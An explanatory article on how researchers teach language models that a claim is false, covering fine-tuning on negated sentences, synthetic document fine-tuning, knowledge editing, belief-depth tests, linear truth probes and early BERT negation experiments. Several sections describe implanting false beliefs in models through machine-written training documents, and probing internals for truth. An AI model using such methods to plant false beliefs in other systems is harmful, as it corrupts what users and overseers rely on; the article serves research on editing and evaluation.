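# Teaching language models that a claim is false: fine-tuning on negated statements and knowledge editing

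## What does it mean to teach a language model that a claim is false?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and it gets its factual knowledge from the text it trains on. Some of that knowledge is wrong or out of date by the time people use the model, so researchers have developed several ways to change it. Much of this work involves adding new facts. A related task is to get a model to treat a claim as false. Researchers have tried training models on negated sentences ("X is not Y"), training them on documents that label a claim as false, and altering selected parts of the model directly. They want to know whether the model then denies the claim however the question is worded, or still affirms it.

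### Prediction, training and prompts

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) note that GPT models reliably predict "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is located in the city of". To produce a longer answer, a program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

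A language model's output depends on its weights, the numbers in the matrices that process every token. GPT-2 XL, which is small by present standards and often used in editing experiments, has 1.5 billion of them. The model recalls where the Space Needle stands only in the sense that its weights give "Seattle" a high probability after a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in". It has no separate table of facts that a developer could correct.

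For each token in a training text, training computes a penalty, −log P(token | preceding tokens), and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it, which makes that token more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new text. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so the model is trained to predict a sentence that denies a claim in the same way as any other sentence. Experiments are needed to find out whether predicting that sentence well changes the model's answers to questions.

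A statement can also reach the model through the prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies at the moment of use. This leaves the weights unchanged, and models use information in the prompt much more flexibly than information from fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, each with the name first. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the description and tested whether it preferred the right name. With the whole data set in the prompt, the model scored nearly perfectly. After plain fine-tuning on the same data, it scored near zero because it always preferred names that had appeared at the end of a sentence during training. Fine-tuning did somewhat better when the facts belonged to a larger, coherent body of knowledge. So a model may interpret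 "not" correctly in a sentence in its prompt and still fail to learn the denial from training on that sentence.

The two routes also differ in how the model presents a claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts into the prompt of Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model went along with such a fact, it almost always cited the prompt as its source, whereas models trained on documents about the fact asserted it as their own knowledge. A denial in the prompt also applies only while the prompt is present, so a developer who wants it to hold in every later conversation has to change the model's weights.

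### A fact, a claim and a belief

Researchers who edit models usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. In an example from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the subject is Danielle Darrieux, a French film actress, the relation is "mother language", and the object is French. Given "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", an unedited model continues with "French". An edit tries to make the model produce a different object, here English, which is called the edit target.

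English is the wrong answer in this example, which comes from CounterFact, a data set of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built around false statements. Before editing, models generally score these statements lower than the true ones. But GPT-2 XL already gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of the cases tested, which is a good reason to measure a model before training as well as after.

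Here, "the claim" means the affirmative statement "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English", and a "denial" is any answer or training sentence that rejects it. "Polarity" means whether a sentence affirms or denies.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) treats editing as a case of belief revision and questions whether language models have coherent, revisable beliefs at all. Experimenters tend to avoid this question. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, say that a model believes a fact if it behaves as though it does. In this sense, "belief" means using a claim consistently across questions and tasks, and implies nothing about inner experience.

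### Denying, replacing and removing

Suppose a model holds that Darrieux's mother tongue is English. A developer who wants to correct this could aim for any of three results. The model might deny the claim ("her mother tongue is not English"), replace it with another ("French, not English"), or lose all knowledge of her mother tongue, so that it neither affirms nor denies the claim. People confuse these aims because all three stop the model from answering "English", but they leave the model in different states.

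A bare denial is the least informative correct answer to the question, because it rules out one language without saying which is right. Suppose a model gives French a probability of 0.90, English 0.04, and all other languages together 0.06. An ideal reasoner who learns that the answer is not English removes the 0.04 and rescales the rest by 1/(1 − 0.04), which raises French from 0.90 to about 0.94. The change is small because English was already unlikely. If the same reasoner instead learns that the answer is not French, English rises to 0.40 and the other languages share 0.60, so no single language replaces French as the clear answer. A replacement claim, which names a new language, puts all the probability on that language, whatever the starting distribution was.

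Some training methods work by raising the probability of a particular word. When the aim is to replace one claim with another, that word is the new answer, but a bare denial names only the answer the model should avoid. Scoring is difficult for the same reason. For questions whose polarity is the reverse of the edit, Liu and colleagues had no single correct answer to check for, so they could check only that one particular answer did not appear.

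A replacement does not always deny the original claim. "Darrieux's mother tongue is French" rules out English only if we assume that a person has one mother tongue, and "Darrieux speaks French" does not rule out "Darrieux speaks English" at all. When a relation can have several objects, a developer who wants the model to learn a denial has to teach it explicitly.

Removing a claim without putting anything in its place is called contraction in logic. The standard theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, distinguishes contraction from expansion, which adds a sentence and removes nothing, and from revision, which adds a sentence and removes others. The closest equivalent to contraction in machine learning is unlearning. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", editing overwrites an answer and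 refusal training enforces abstention, while unlearning aims for the model that would have resulted from training without the data in question. That model might still answer the question. If a developer removes every page that calls Darrieux a native speaker of English, and other pages about her remain, the correct result could well be a model that answers "French".

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, divide the aim further into untraining, which undoes the influence of a given set of training examples, and unlearning, which also covers everything else of the kind those examples came from. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) describes a hybrid, in which the target of the edit is a sentence such as "I don't know". Mechanically, this is a replacement, though from outside it resembles removal.

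### What the model holds beforehand

The same denial can be redundant, informative or revolutionary, depending on what the model held before training.

Most models already disbelieve the claim that Darrieux's mother tongue is English. If such a model is trained on "her mother tongue is not English" and then answers "no" when asked whether it is, this proves very little, since it would have answered "no" anyway. The correct answer shows only that the training did no harm, so it is more useful to check whether the model has become more inclined to answer "English" than it was before training.

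If a model has no view on a claim, because the subject is invented or the event happened after its training data ends, it can learn that the claim is false only from the new training. If it stays ignorant, the training has failed to teach the denial, though harmlessly. If it affirms the claim, the new training is probably the cause. In practice, though, a model often leans one way on an event it knows nothing about. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted false claims about events after the cutoff of Llama 3.3 70B, such as that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, the group of emerging economies. Before this training, the model already leaned towards many of the claims. The experimenters had picked surprising events, and a story in which the surprise never happened sounds plausible. At that stage the model also declined to answer about half the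 open questions on these events, so its measured leaning on those questions covers only the answers it gave.

The hardest case is a model that already believes the claim, such as one that believes Darrieux's mother tongue is French and must learn to deny it. The model has to reverse its belief and either give another answer or withhold one. Slocum and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how hard this is, since they trained models to affirm false claims rather than deny claims. Across 24 false claims, the probability that the model gave to the false answer before training predicted how well the claim took hold afterwards, with r² near 0.6 on most of their measures (1 would be perfect prediction). Teaching a model to deny something it firmly believes also means teaching it something it finds implausible, so it should meet the same resistance. A low success rate in this case therefore needs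 a different explanation from a low success rate when the model had no view, and averaging the two cases hides the difference.

### Two forms of denial, three ways of delivering it

Internal negation puts the word "not" inside the sentence that contains the claim, as in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English." No part of that sentence affirms the claim, although all of the claim's content words appear in their usual order.

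A separate disclaimer calls a claim false, but the text that makes the claim still affirms it. Slocum and colleagues put such a disclaimer at the top of their training documents, describing each as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". The document that followed, typically about 500 tokens long, presented the claim as plain fact, so a reader had to remember the disclaimer and apply it to every sentence. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, models easily picked out the disclaimer and recognised the content as false. This does not show whether they do anything comparable while training on the document.

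Experimenters have three main ways to put either form into a model's weights. They can fine-tune the model on short negated sentences. They can use synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on many machine-written articles, textbook passages and similar documents about one claim, with or without a notice that the claim is false. Or they can use knowledge editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT, which compute a change to a few chosen weights so that the model produces the edit target after a given prompt.

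### What can come out

The developer hopes the model will consistently treat the claim as false. The model should reject it in a yes-or-no question, not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and not assume that English is her mother language when it writes her biography or plans an interview with her.

A leak occurs when a model affirms a claim or acts on it after training meant to make the model deny it. Liu and colleagues report that edited models tend to produce "English" whether or not the edit contained the word "not". A leak can appear in a model's actions even when its answers are correct, because the two can differ. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements and then had the models' factual answers feed into a card game about capital cities. Asked directly, the models chose the false answer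 in 95.8–100% of cases. In the game, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over models with matched truthful training. Conversely, even when models answered the direct question correctly, their decisions still shifted towards the false answer. Similarly, a model that says "no, not English" when asked could still book an English-speaking interviewer.

A model can also fall between steady denial and a general leak, denying the claim in one wording or task and affirming it in another. Slocum and colleagues saw this in a model they had trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it. An experimenter who had tried only one of these tasks would have wrongly concluded that the model consistently accepted the law or consistently rejected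 it.

Finally, the model may show no knowledge of the matter. This outcome is the easiest to misread, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, gave two small models identical training on the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". Both could complete that sentence almost without error. When prompted with a list entry, "- Capital of X:", one model gave the right capital 0.0% of the time and the other 97.7%. They differed only in their earlier training, where the successful model had seen other facts in five different forms and the unsuccessful one had seen them only as statements. A model's failure to answer one wording is therefore weak evidence either that it never learned a denial or that it no longer stores the claim.

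## How can one tell whether a model denies a claim?

Because a model can deny a claim in one wording and affirm it in another, experimenters ask about the claim in several ways and compare the answers. Slocum and colleagues built a large set of such tests to measure "belief depth", or how deeply a model holds a claim implanted by training. They divide it into generality (the model uses the claim in related tasks), robustness (it keeps to the claim under scrutiny) and internal representations (the numbers it computes while reading the claim resemble those for true statements). One of the false claims they implanted was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. To test for denial, an experimenter can run the same tests and look for the opposite result, though some of the results are then harder to interpret.

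### Questions that name the claim

The simplest test is to have the model complete the affirmative sentence, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". This requires only the probabilities of the next token, and it catches the most obvious failure, a model that answers "English". It is much worse at confirming a denial, since a model that answers "French" may just have kept its old answer. The test also gives the model little chance to reject English explicitly, since few writers would continue the sentence with "not English".

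Completing the negated sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English" correctly denies the claim, though "German" or "Korean" would be just as true. A model that has merely become more likely to produce "English" after Darrieux's name also passes this test. The test is therefore most useful alongside the affirmative sentence, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". If a model completes both with "English", its answers contradict each other, and the word "not" may have had no effect on its output.

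A true-or-false question lets the model reject the claim explicitly. However, a model may be biased towards one answer, and a model that answers "false" to everything would appear to deny the claim perfectly. The experimenter therefore also has to ask about the negated sentence and about some true statements on the same subject.

A multiple-choice question makes a model pick an answer even if it has learned nothing about the subject. In the version that Slocum and colleagues used, one of the two options agrees with the implanted claim and the other with the truth. A model that gives "French" a slightly higher probability than "English" gets the same score as one that gives "English" almost none.

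Open questions ("What was Danielle Darrieux's mother language?") come closest to ordinary use because they offer no options, but the answers are harder to score. On their 24 false claims, Slocum and colleagues got similar results from open questions and two-option questions. In a third format, they showed the model two long descriptions, one of a world where the claim was true and one of a world where it was false, and asked it to reason about which was more likely. On the most implausible claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, the trained models no longer sided strongly with the claim. Seeing both descriptions together evidently helped the models recognise the false one, but few users would supply both.

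Translating open questions can also test whether a model has learned more than a string of words. Slocum and colleagues translated theirs into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Their models had been trained on the false claims only in English, but affirmed them about as often in the other languages. The same test would reveal a model that denies a claim only in the language of its training text.

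### Do the answers agree with each other?

A model that thinks a sentence is probably true should think its negation is probably false. If A is the sentence, this means

P("true" | A) + P("true" | not A) = 1.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* measures how far a model departs from this rule. The researchers trained a small model, with 83 million weights, from scratch. Its training text described people, places and relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, but the researchers made up some of the links between them. The text contained plain statements, judgements that a statement was true or false, and compound sentences with "not", "and" and "or". The researchers then edited facts one at a time by fine-tuning a small part of the model.

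The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.22 before editing and 0.23 after. Almost all of the inconsistency therefore existed before the edit, and an experimenter who tested only the edited model could have blamed the edit for it.

The researchers also compared the probability that the model completed a sentence with a given object against the probability that it called the completed sentence true. These should be equal, but they differed by 0.40 on average before editing and by 0.52 afterwards, even though the edited model completed the edited sentence correctly every time. In one case, the researchers edited the model to say that Grace Stone Coates was educated at San Salvador University. It learned to complete the sentence that way, which the completion test alone would count as a success, but it did not come to judge the same sentence true.

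These figures don't carry over directly to large models. The small model memorised its training sentences, including those with "not", but apparently never learned what the word means. The method is still useful for larger models, although consistent answers can be wrong. A model that gives a false claim a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1 satisfies the rule that the two sum to 1, but still treats the claim as probably true. A model that gives both 0.5 also satisfies the rule, but favours neither. A model that rates every statement as likely, giving both 0.9, misses by 0.8.

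*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* lists three possible causes of inconsistent answers: a poor editing method, a model that can't keep its beliefs consistent, or a model that imitates the various authors of its training text, who disagreed with one another. On the third view, a denial might hold when the model writes like an encyclopaedia but fail when it writes like a gossip column, even though no single belief has changed. Varying the style of the questions as well as their wording would help detect this.

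### Tasks that use the claim without naming it

Someone who believes cakes bake at 450°F will act on it even when nobody mentions the temperature. Slocum and colleagues used this idea to test generality in three ways. They gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about direct consequences of the claim, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens. They also asked for rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out.

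Tasks that require a model to apply a claim in other contexts can reveal differences that direct questions miss. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but clearly worse on tasks that required them to apply the claim.

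The measured effect of training also depends on how close the task is to the training text. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their views shifted less on questions further from the training material, but the training still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. A small effect on a distant task therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from the training.

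Denials are harder to test in this way, because a bare denial often has no definite consequences. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* gives the example of a British prime minister who no longer lives at 10 Downing Street. Many other addresses are possible, with little reason to prefer one, so nobody can say which the model should give. Likewise, if the model books an interviewer for Darrieux, the experimenter can mark an English speaker as a leak, but choosing a French speaker shows only that the model had another answer available.

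### Pressure to reconsider

Robustness tests check whether a model keeps its answer when given a reason to doubt it. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that stated the implanted claim, and had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim over four turns.

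Pressure of this kind can distinguish a model that accepts a claim from one that is pretending to. Slocum and colleagues compared models trained on synthetic documents with a model that had no such training and was told to pretend that a false claim was true. The pretending model scored well on open questions and multiple choice, but did badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The trained models mostly kept affirming their claims. Good scores on direct questions alone therefore don't show that a model accepts a claim, and presumably they don't show that it denies one either.

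Asking a model to criticise a text is a flawed test because the request hints that something in the text is false. This may partly explain why the model that solved physics problems with an inverse cube law could still identify the law as an error. But a model can miss the false claim despite the hint. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022, when they had rejected it. When asked what was false in a text that reported the approval, the model raised a minor objection about the status of a six-week abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

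If a model has been trained to deny a claim, asking it to find errors in a text that affirms the claim makes the test easier, because the request suggests that the text is wrong. A harder test is to tell the model that its recent training was false. If it denies the claim only because of that training, it may go back to affirming it.

A test that adds evidence to the prompt also needs to measure how much similar evidence shifts a model's answers about things it ordinarily knows. When Slocum and colleagues gave a trained model simulated web search results describing the truth, it affirmed the implanted claim much less often. But false search results moved the untrained model about as far toward the false claim, even though its ordinary knowledge was correct. Models generally defer to authoritative text, so a model that abandons its denial after reading a confident article may have held that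 denial at least as firmly as its ordinary knowledge.

### Turning answers into scores

Researchers commonly use two rules to decide whether a model has given a particular answer in a short completion. Exact match requires the model to produce the target word, while a comparison rule requires only that the target word be more probable than the old answer. Suppose an edit is meant to change the answer from "French" to "English", and the edited model gives "English" a probability of 0.05, "French" 0.03, and "widely" 0.40. The edit succeeds under the comparison rule because "English" is more probable than "French", but it fails under exact match because the model would produce "widely". Published success rates for the same edit can therefore differ greatly depending on the rule.

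Both rules are too coarse for denials. Suppose a model gives French a probability of 0.90 and English 0.04, and training on "not English" changes these to 0.60 and 0.30. Neither rule detects a leak, because French is still the top answer, even though English has become more than seven times as probable. An experimenter has to record the probabilities to see this change.

Probabilities can also mislead. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* notes that a model can express 80% confidence either by assigning an answer a probability of 0.8 or by assigning a probability near 1 to a sentence that ends "I am 80% sure of it". Similarly, a model might continue with "English, according to a mistaken biography". A program that checks only the first word would score this denial as a leak.

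Longer answers need a reader, and experimenters often use another language model as the judge. Slocum and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet a description of the true state of affairs, a description of the false one, the question and the answer. The judge then decided which description the answer agreed with, or marked it ambiguous. They left ambiguous answers out of the scores, so a denial rate computed in their way is

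denials / (denials + leaks).

A denial rate calculated only over answered questions can hide a change in how often the model answers. The model that declined about half the open questions on events after its cutoff, for example, declined only about 20% of them once fine-tuned. Suppose a model is asked 100 such questions. Before training, it answers 50 and denies the claim in 40 of them, a rate of 80%. After training, it answers 80 and denies the claim in 60, a rate of 75%. The rate has fallen although the model denies the claim more often, and its leaks have doubled from 10 to 20. Reporting the numbers of denials, leaks and declined questions avoids the problem.

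Answers that never mention the false claim are also hard to score. When Slocum and colleagues asked about a claim's consequences, they told the judge to count such answers as agreeing with the truth. For numerical estimates, they told it to mark them ambiguous. Each rule makes sense for its task, since a model that has never heard of a surprising event won't mention it. But if the aim is to measure denial, the first rule gives a perfect score to a model that knows nothing about the subject. Counting how often the model mentions the subject doesn't solve this, because a model can mention a claim in order to reject it.

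Each of these scores needs to be compared with the untrained model's score on the same questions, under the same rules and with the same judge. The choice of claims also affects the comparison. According to *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, nearly all evaluations of editing measure how well a method turns a true answer into a false one, which earlier work had found easier than correcting a model's mistakes. A high success rate in such a test may therefore overstate how well the method would teach a model to deny a false claim it believes.

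### Probing for truth inside the model

Answers are not the only evidence. As a model reads a statement, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear truth probe is a small separate classifier that tries to read from these whether the statement is true. If **a** is the list of activations and **w** a list of weights, the probe computes

ŷ = σ(**w** · **a**),

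where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To find **w**, the experimenter collects activations for statements known to be true or false. In the simplest version, the mass-mean probe, **w** is the average for the true statements minus the average for the false ones.

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on 200 true and false statements about categories, such as whether a name belonged to a company or a plant. For most of the implanted claims, the probe rated the claim true and the real fact false, both in models trained on documents and in models that had only read the claim in a prompt. Yet the prompted models often dropped the claim under pressure, so a model may not firmly believe a claim that a standard probe rates true.

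In a stricter test, they trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false and 20 true claims, and added 20 topics on which they had not trained it. They then trained a probe to find a single direction in the activations that separated true from false across all 60 topics, each time training it on 59 topics and testing it on the one left out. The probe recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on all those about events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five about other recent events.

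Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. Slocum and colleagues examined what a probe of this kind had detected and found signs of falsehood, but also of hypothetical scenarios and of how normal or surprising a text was. Their training documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have detected the documents' style. Format also matters, because when they moved the standard probe from multiple-choice statements to chat answers, it rated many false claims true even in the untrained model.

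The obvious way to test for denial is to probe negated statements as well. One experimenter tried this in a small study of two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, after training each on documents about a false claim. The probe's own training data included negated sentences so that it would not treat "not" as a sign of falsehood. For each claim, the experimenter probed 20 likely consequences and 20 negations of such consequences. For the claim that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet, one consequence was that schools had updated their science curricula, and its negation was that they had not.

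In the 3-billion-weight model trained on false baking advice, the probe's average score for the consequences rose by 0.27, from 0.48 to 0.75. If the probe had treated each negation as the opposite of its consequence, the average score for the negations would have fallen by the same amount, but it fell by only 0.06. In the larger model trained on the same advice, the score for the claim itself rose by 0.38, while the score for the consequences hardly changed. These averages are rough because each group had only 20 statements, but they suggest that a model can adopt a claim without rejecting its opposite to the same degree.

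The study also found that the probe became less reliable after training. In the larger model, the gap between the probe's average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false claims. Training on ordinary dialogue left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so false content is not the only possible cause. Anyone who uses a probe to measure a denial should first check that it still separates obvious truths from obvious falsehoods.

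### Ten answers scored

In an invented example, a developer trains a model on sentences saying that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, then tests it with ten prompts.

| | Test | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete: "Her mother language is" | "English" | leak |
| 2 | Complete: "Her mother language is not" | "English" | denial |
| 3 | True or false: it is English | "False" | denial |
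| 4 | True or false: it is not English | "False" | leak |
| 5 | Choose: English or French | "French" | denial |
| 6 | What was her mother language? | "French" | denial |
| 7 | Write a short biography | No mention of language | unclear |
| 8 | Book an interviewer who speaks her mother language | Books an English speaker | leak |
| 9 | Find the error in "She grew up speaking English" | "She grew up speaking French, not English" | denial |
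| 10 | Answer question 6 again after an objection | "I can't be certain" | unclear |

Over ten prompts, the model denies the claim five times, leaks three times and gives two unclear answers, so the denial rate is 50% and the leak rate is 30%. If the developer leaves out the unclear answers, as Slocum and colleagues did, the rates rise to 5/8 = 62.5% and 3/8 = 37.5%.

The contradiction rate can be defined as the share of pairs of clear answers in which one answer affirms the claim and the other denies it. Eight clear answers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and 5 × 3 = 15 of them conflict, or about 54%. The maximum for eight answers is 16/28, or about 57%, when they split evenly. Judging by prompts 1 to 4, the rate seems to be so high because the model gives the same response with or without "not". It completes both sentences with "English" and calls both statements false.

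Other scoring rules would change the result. Answers 5 and 6 count as denials only if we assume that Darrieux had one mother language. A judge who required an explicit rejection of English would mark them unclear, lowering the denial rate over all ten prompts to 30%. If the judge instead treated silence as agreement with the truth, the biography would count as a denial and the original rate would rise to 60%.

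Now suppose the same model gave seven denials, one leak and two unclear answers before training. In that case, training lowered the denial rate from 70% to 50% and tripled the leaks. Without the earlier scores, the developer might have mistaken five denials out of ten for partial success.

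## What did early models learn from negated training sentences?

The first experiments on this question used BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT takes a sentence with one word replaced by a marker. It uses the words on both sides to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the most probable word fills the gap.

Even the larger of BERT's two standard versions has only 340 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Researchers could therefore train copies from scratch and choose exactly which sentences to include. When such a copy completes a negated sentence correctly, they know whether that sentence was in its training data.

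### Robins, birds and the word "not"

Ordinary BERT handled "not" badly without extra training on negated sentences. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) compared the probabilities it gave to "bird" and "tree" as endings for "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", and did the same for 17 other subjects, such as daisies and hammers. Both versions of BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negated ones. For "A robin is not a ___", the larger version's top two words were "robin" and "bird".

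Ettinger took these sentences from a 1983 psychology experiment, in which a fast electrical response in readers' brains also indicated that "bird" was the expected ending, with or without "not". BERT did much better on sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". The larger version gave the true ending the higher probability in every negated sentence of this kind, though there were only a few. People rarely need to write that a robin is not a tree, but Ettinger suspects that BERT's training text often included statements like the one about smokers.

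The eighteen subjects in the original test are also a small sample. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) built two sets of about 750 sentence pairs each and counted how often the word "not" changed a model's top prediction. The smaller BERT's prediction changed in 16.7% of the original pairs, but in 53.5% of one new set and 35.9% of the other. The original test therefore made BERT look less sensitive to "not" than it was. But this measure counts any change as a success, even a switch from "bird" to "robin".

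Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested a wider range of facts. They inserted a negation into each sentence of LAMA, a fill-in-the-gap collection that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) had used in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to measure how many facts a model could recall. This gave them 42,867 negated sentences. The larger BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. It also completed "Platonism is not named after ___" with "Plato". It got some negated sentences right, such as when it named Ferrari, Fiat and BMW as companies that do not own Lexus.

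Kassner and Schütze measured the effect of "not" across all these sentences by comparing how a model ranked the possible words with and without it. For the five models they tested, the rank correlation was mostly above 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. A high correlation can be reasonable, because a sensible ending for "was not born in ___" is still a city, so they also compared pairs of affirmative sentences about different people. Changing the person, such as from Einstein to Newton, generally changed the ranking more than inserting "not" did.

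A simpler measure, how often the top word stayed the same, gave lower figures. For the larger BERT, these ranged from 0.3% to 54.2% depending on the type of fact. The lowest figure was for dates of birth, where the model often completed the negated sentences with nonsense. A change in the top word is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the negation.

### Equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences

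Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT had seen too few negated sentences. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) cites an estimate that about 25% of English sentences contain a negation, but very few deny a particular fact about birds or Plato. To remove the imbalance, Kassner and Schütze trained the smaller BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of negated and affirmative sentences.

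The corpus described 200 subjects with 20 adjectives, which formed ten pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad". The subjects fell into ten groups of 20, and members of a group shared the same properties. If a group was good, the corpus could contain both "x is good" and "x is not bad" for each member.

For 70% of the subjects, the model was trained on every true sentence, both affirmative and negated. For each of the rest, it was trained on only the affirmative sentences or only the negated ones, and the experimenters held out the others for testing. A model trained on "x is good" then had to complete "x is not ___". It could have inferred the answer from the opposites, since good things were never bad, or from the other members of the group, many of which were described as "not bad" in the training sentences.

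| | Affirmative, seen in training | Negated, seen in training | Affirmative, new | Negated, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained to fill gaps | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| BERT fine-tuned to judge sentences true or false | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first row shows that BERT could memorise negated sentences as well as affirmative ones, but rarely got unseen sentences of either kind right. The figure of 0.2 is in some doubt, because Kassner and Schütze say in their appendix that accuracy on new sentences levelled off around 0.5. Guessing would also score 0.5, since half the adjectives are correct for any gap. They do not explain the difference between the two figures.

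A score of 0.5 would mean the model had learned nothing about the missing sentences. A score of 0.2 would be worse than guessing, which could happen if the model often completed "x is not ___" with an adjective it had seen in "x is ___". Either way, the model failed to generalise, even though it was trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. So the rarity of negation in ordinary text can't be the whole explanation, although it may well make the problem worse.

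### Why "not small" is easier to learn than "not"

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, looked more closely at what BERT could infer. They again trained it from scratch, this time on facts built from artificial words, with a separate corpus for each of six logical rules. The negation rule linked opposites. For example, if Jupiter is big, then Jupiter is not small. The corpus for this rule contained many such pairs, but the experimenters held back one half of some pairs and tested whether BERT could supply it.

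BERT recalled 99.98% of the facts it had seen but completed only 20.54% of the held-back ones correctly. It completed 98.28% of the held-back facts correctly when the rule was instead that two phrases mean the same thing, such as "can" and "is able to".

The first corpus used 1,000 attributes, which were artificial stand-ins for words like "big" and "small". When the experimenters cut the number to 125, the score for negation rose from about 21% to 91%. With fewer attributes, each pair of opposites appears more often in a corpus of the same size, so BERT gets many examples of one word following "is" and its opposite following "is not" for the same subject. It can pass the test by learning these pairs one at a time, without learning anything about "not" that would apply to a new word.

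A further experiment showed that this is roughly what had happened. Kassner and colleagues added a second set of attributes that had no opposites and used them in random facts, some affirmative and some negated. After training, they added "not" to the affirmative facts and removed it from the negated ones. In 38% of cases, BERT predicted the same attribute both with and without "not". For example, after learning that x is not red, it would often also complete "x is" with "red". There were so many attributes that guessing would rarely produce this result. BERT still learned the opposites in this experiment, so the failure was specific to attributes without one.

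The 38% figure combines facts that BERT learned in the affirmative with facts it learned in the negative, so it isn't a leak rate in the sense used here. BERT also didn't necessarily reject the attribute correctly in the other 62%, since it may have predicted something unrelated. Even so, this is an early case of a model training on a negated sentence and then producing the affirmative version.

Most denials a developer might want to teach are of the harder kind, because they don't imply a single alternative. For example, having learned thousands of pairs of opposites would not help a model with the sentence "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not English".

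Symmetry, another of the six rules, shows that a model can score well without learning a rule correctly. BERT appeared to have learned that if Barack is married to Michelle, then Michelle is married to Barack, and it got 98.40% of the held-back facts right. But it treated nearly every relation as symmetric, including those that the experimenters had filled with random facts. When they added relations with clear evidence against symmetry, BERT recognised only 14.85% of the new cases as non-symmetric. It had not learned when the rule doesn't apply. Learning "not" requires a model to learn a similar limit, because it has to stop making a prediction that the rest of the sentence supports.

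These models were small and were trained on artificial corpora. Kassner and colleagues point out that each corpus taught a single rule, without the varied contexts that might help a model in natural text. Larger models trained on ordinary text have more such contexts to learn from. But the small model in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, which was trained on more varied sentences, had the same trouble with "not".

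### Judging a sentence true or false

Surprisingly, when Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned BERT to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly, including the negated ones (second row of the table above). The false sentences were true ones with a "not" inserted or removed, so the model had to use that word to tell them apart.

A model that learns to fill gaps is trained only on true sentences, and "x is not good" is never marked as an error. The classifier is trained on both "x is good" and "x is not good", with opposite labels, so it can't get both right unless "not" affects its answer.

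Memorising a negated sentence, judging whether it is true and using it to answer questions are therefore separate abilities. A model may complete "Darrieux's mother tongue is not ___" with "English" because it has memorised the sentence, and it may also label the whole sentence as true. It could still answer "English" when someone asks what her mother tongue was.

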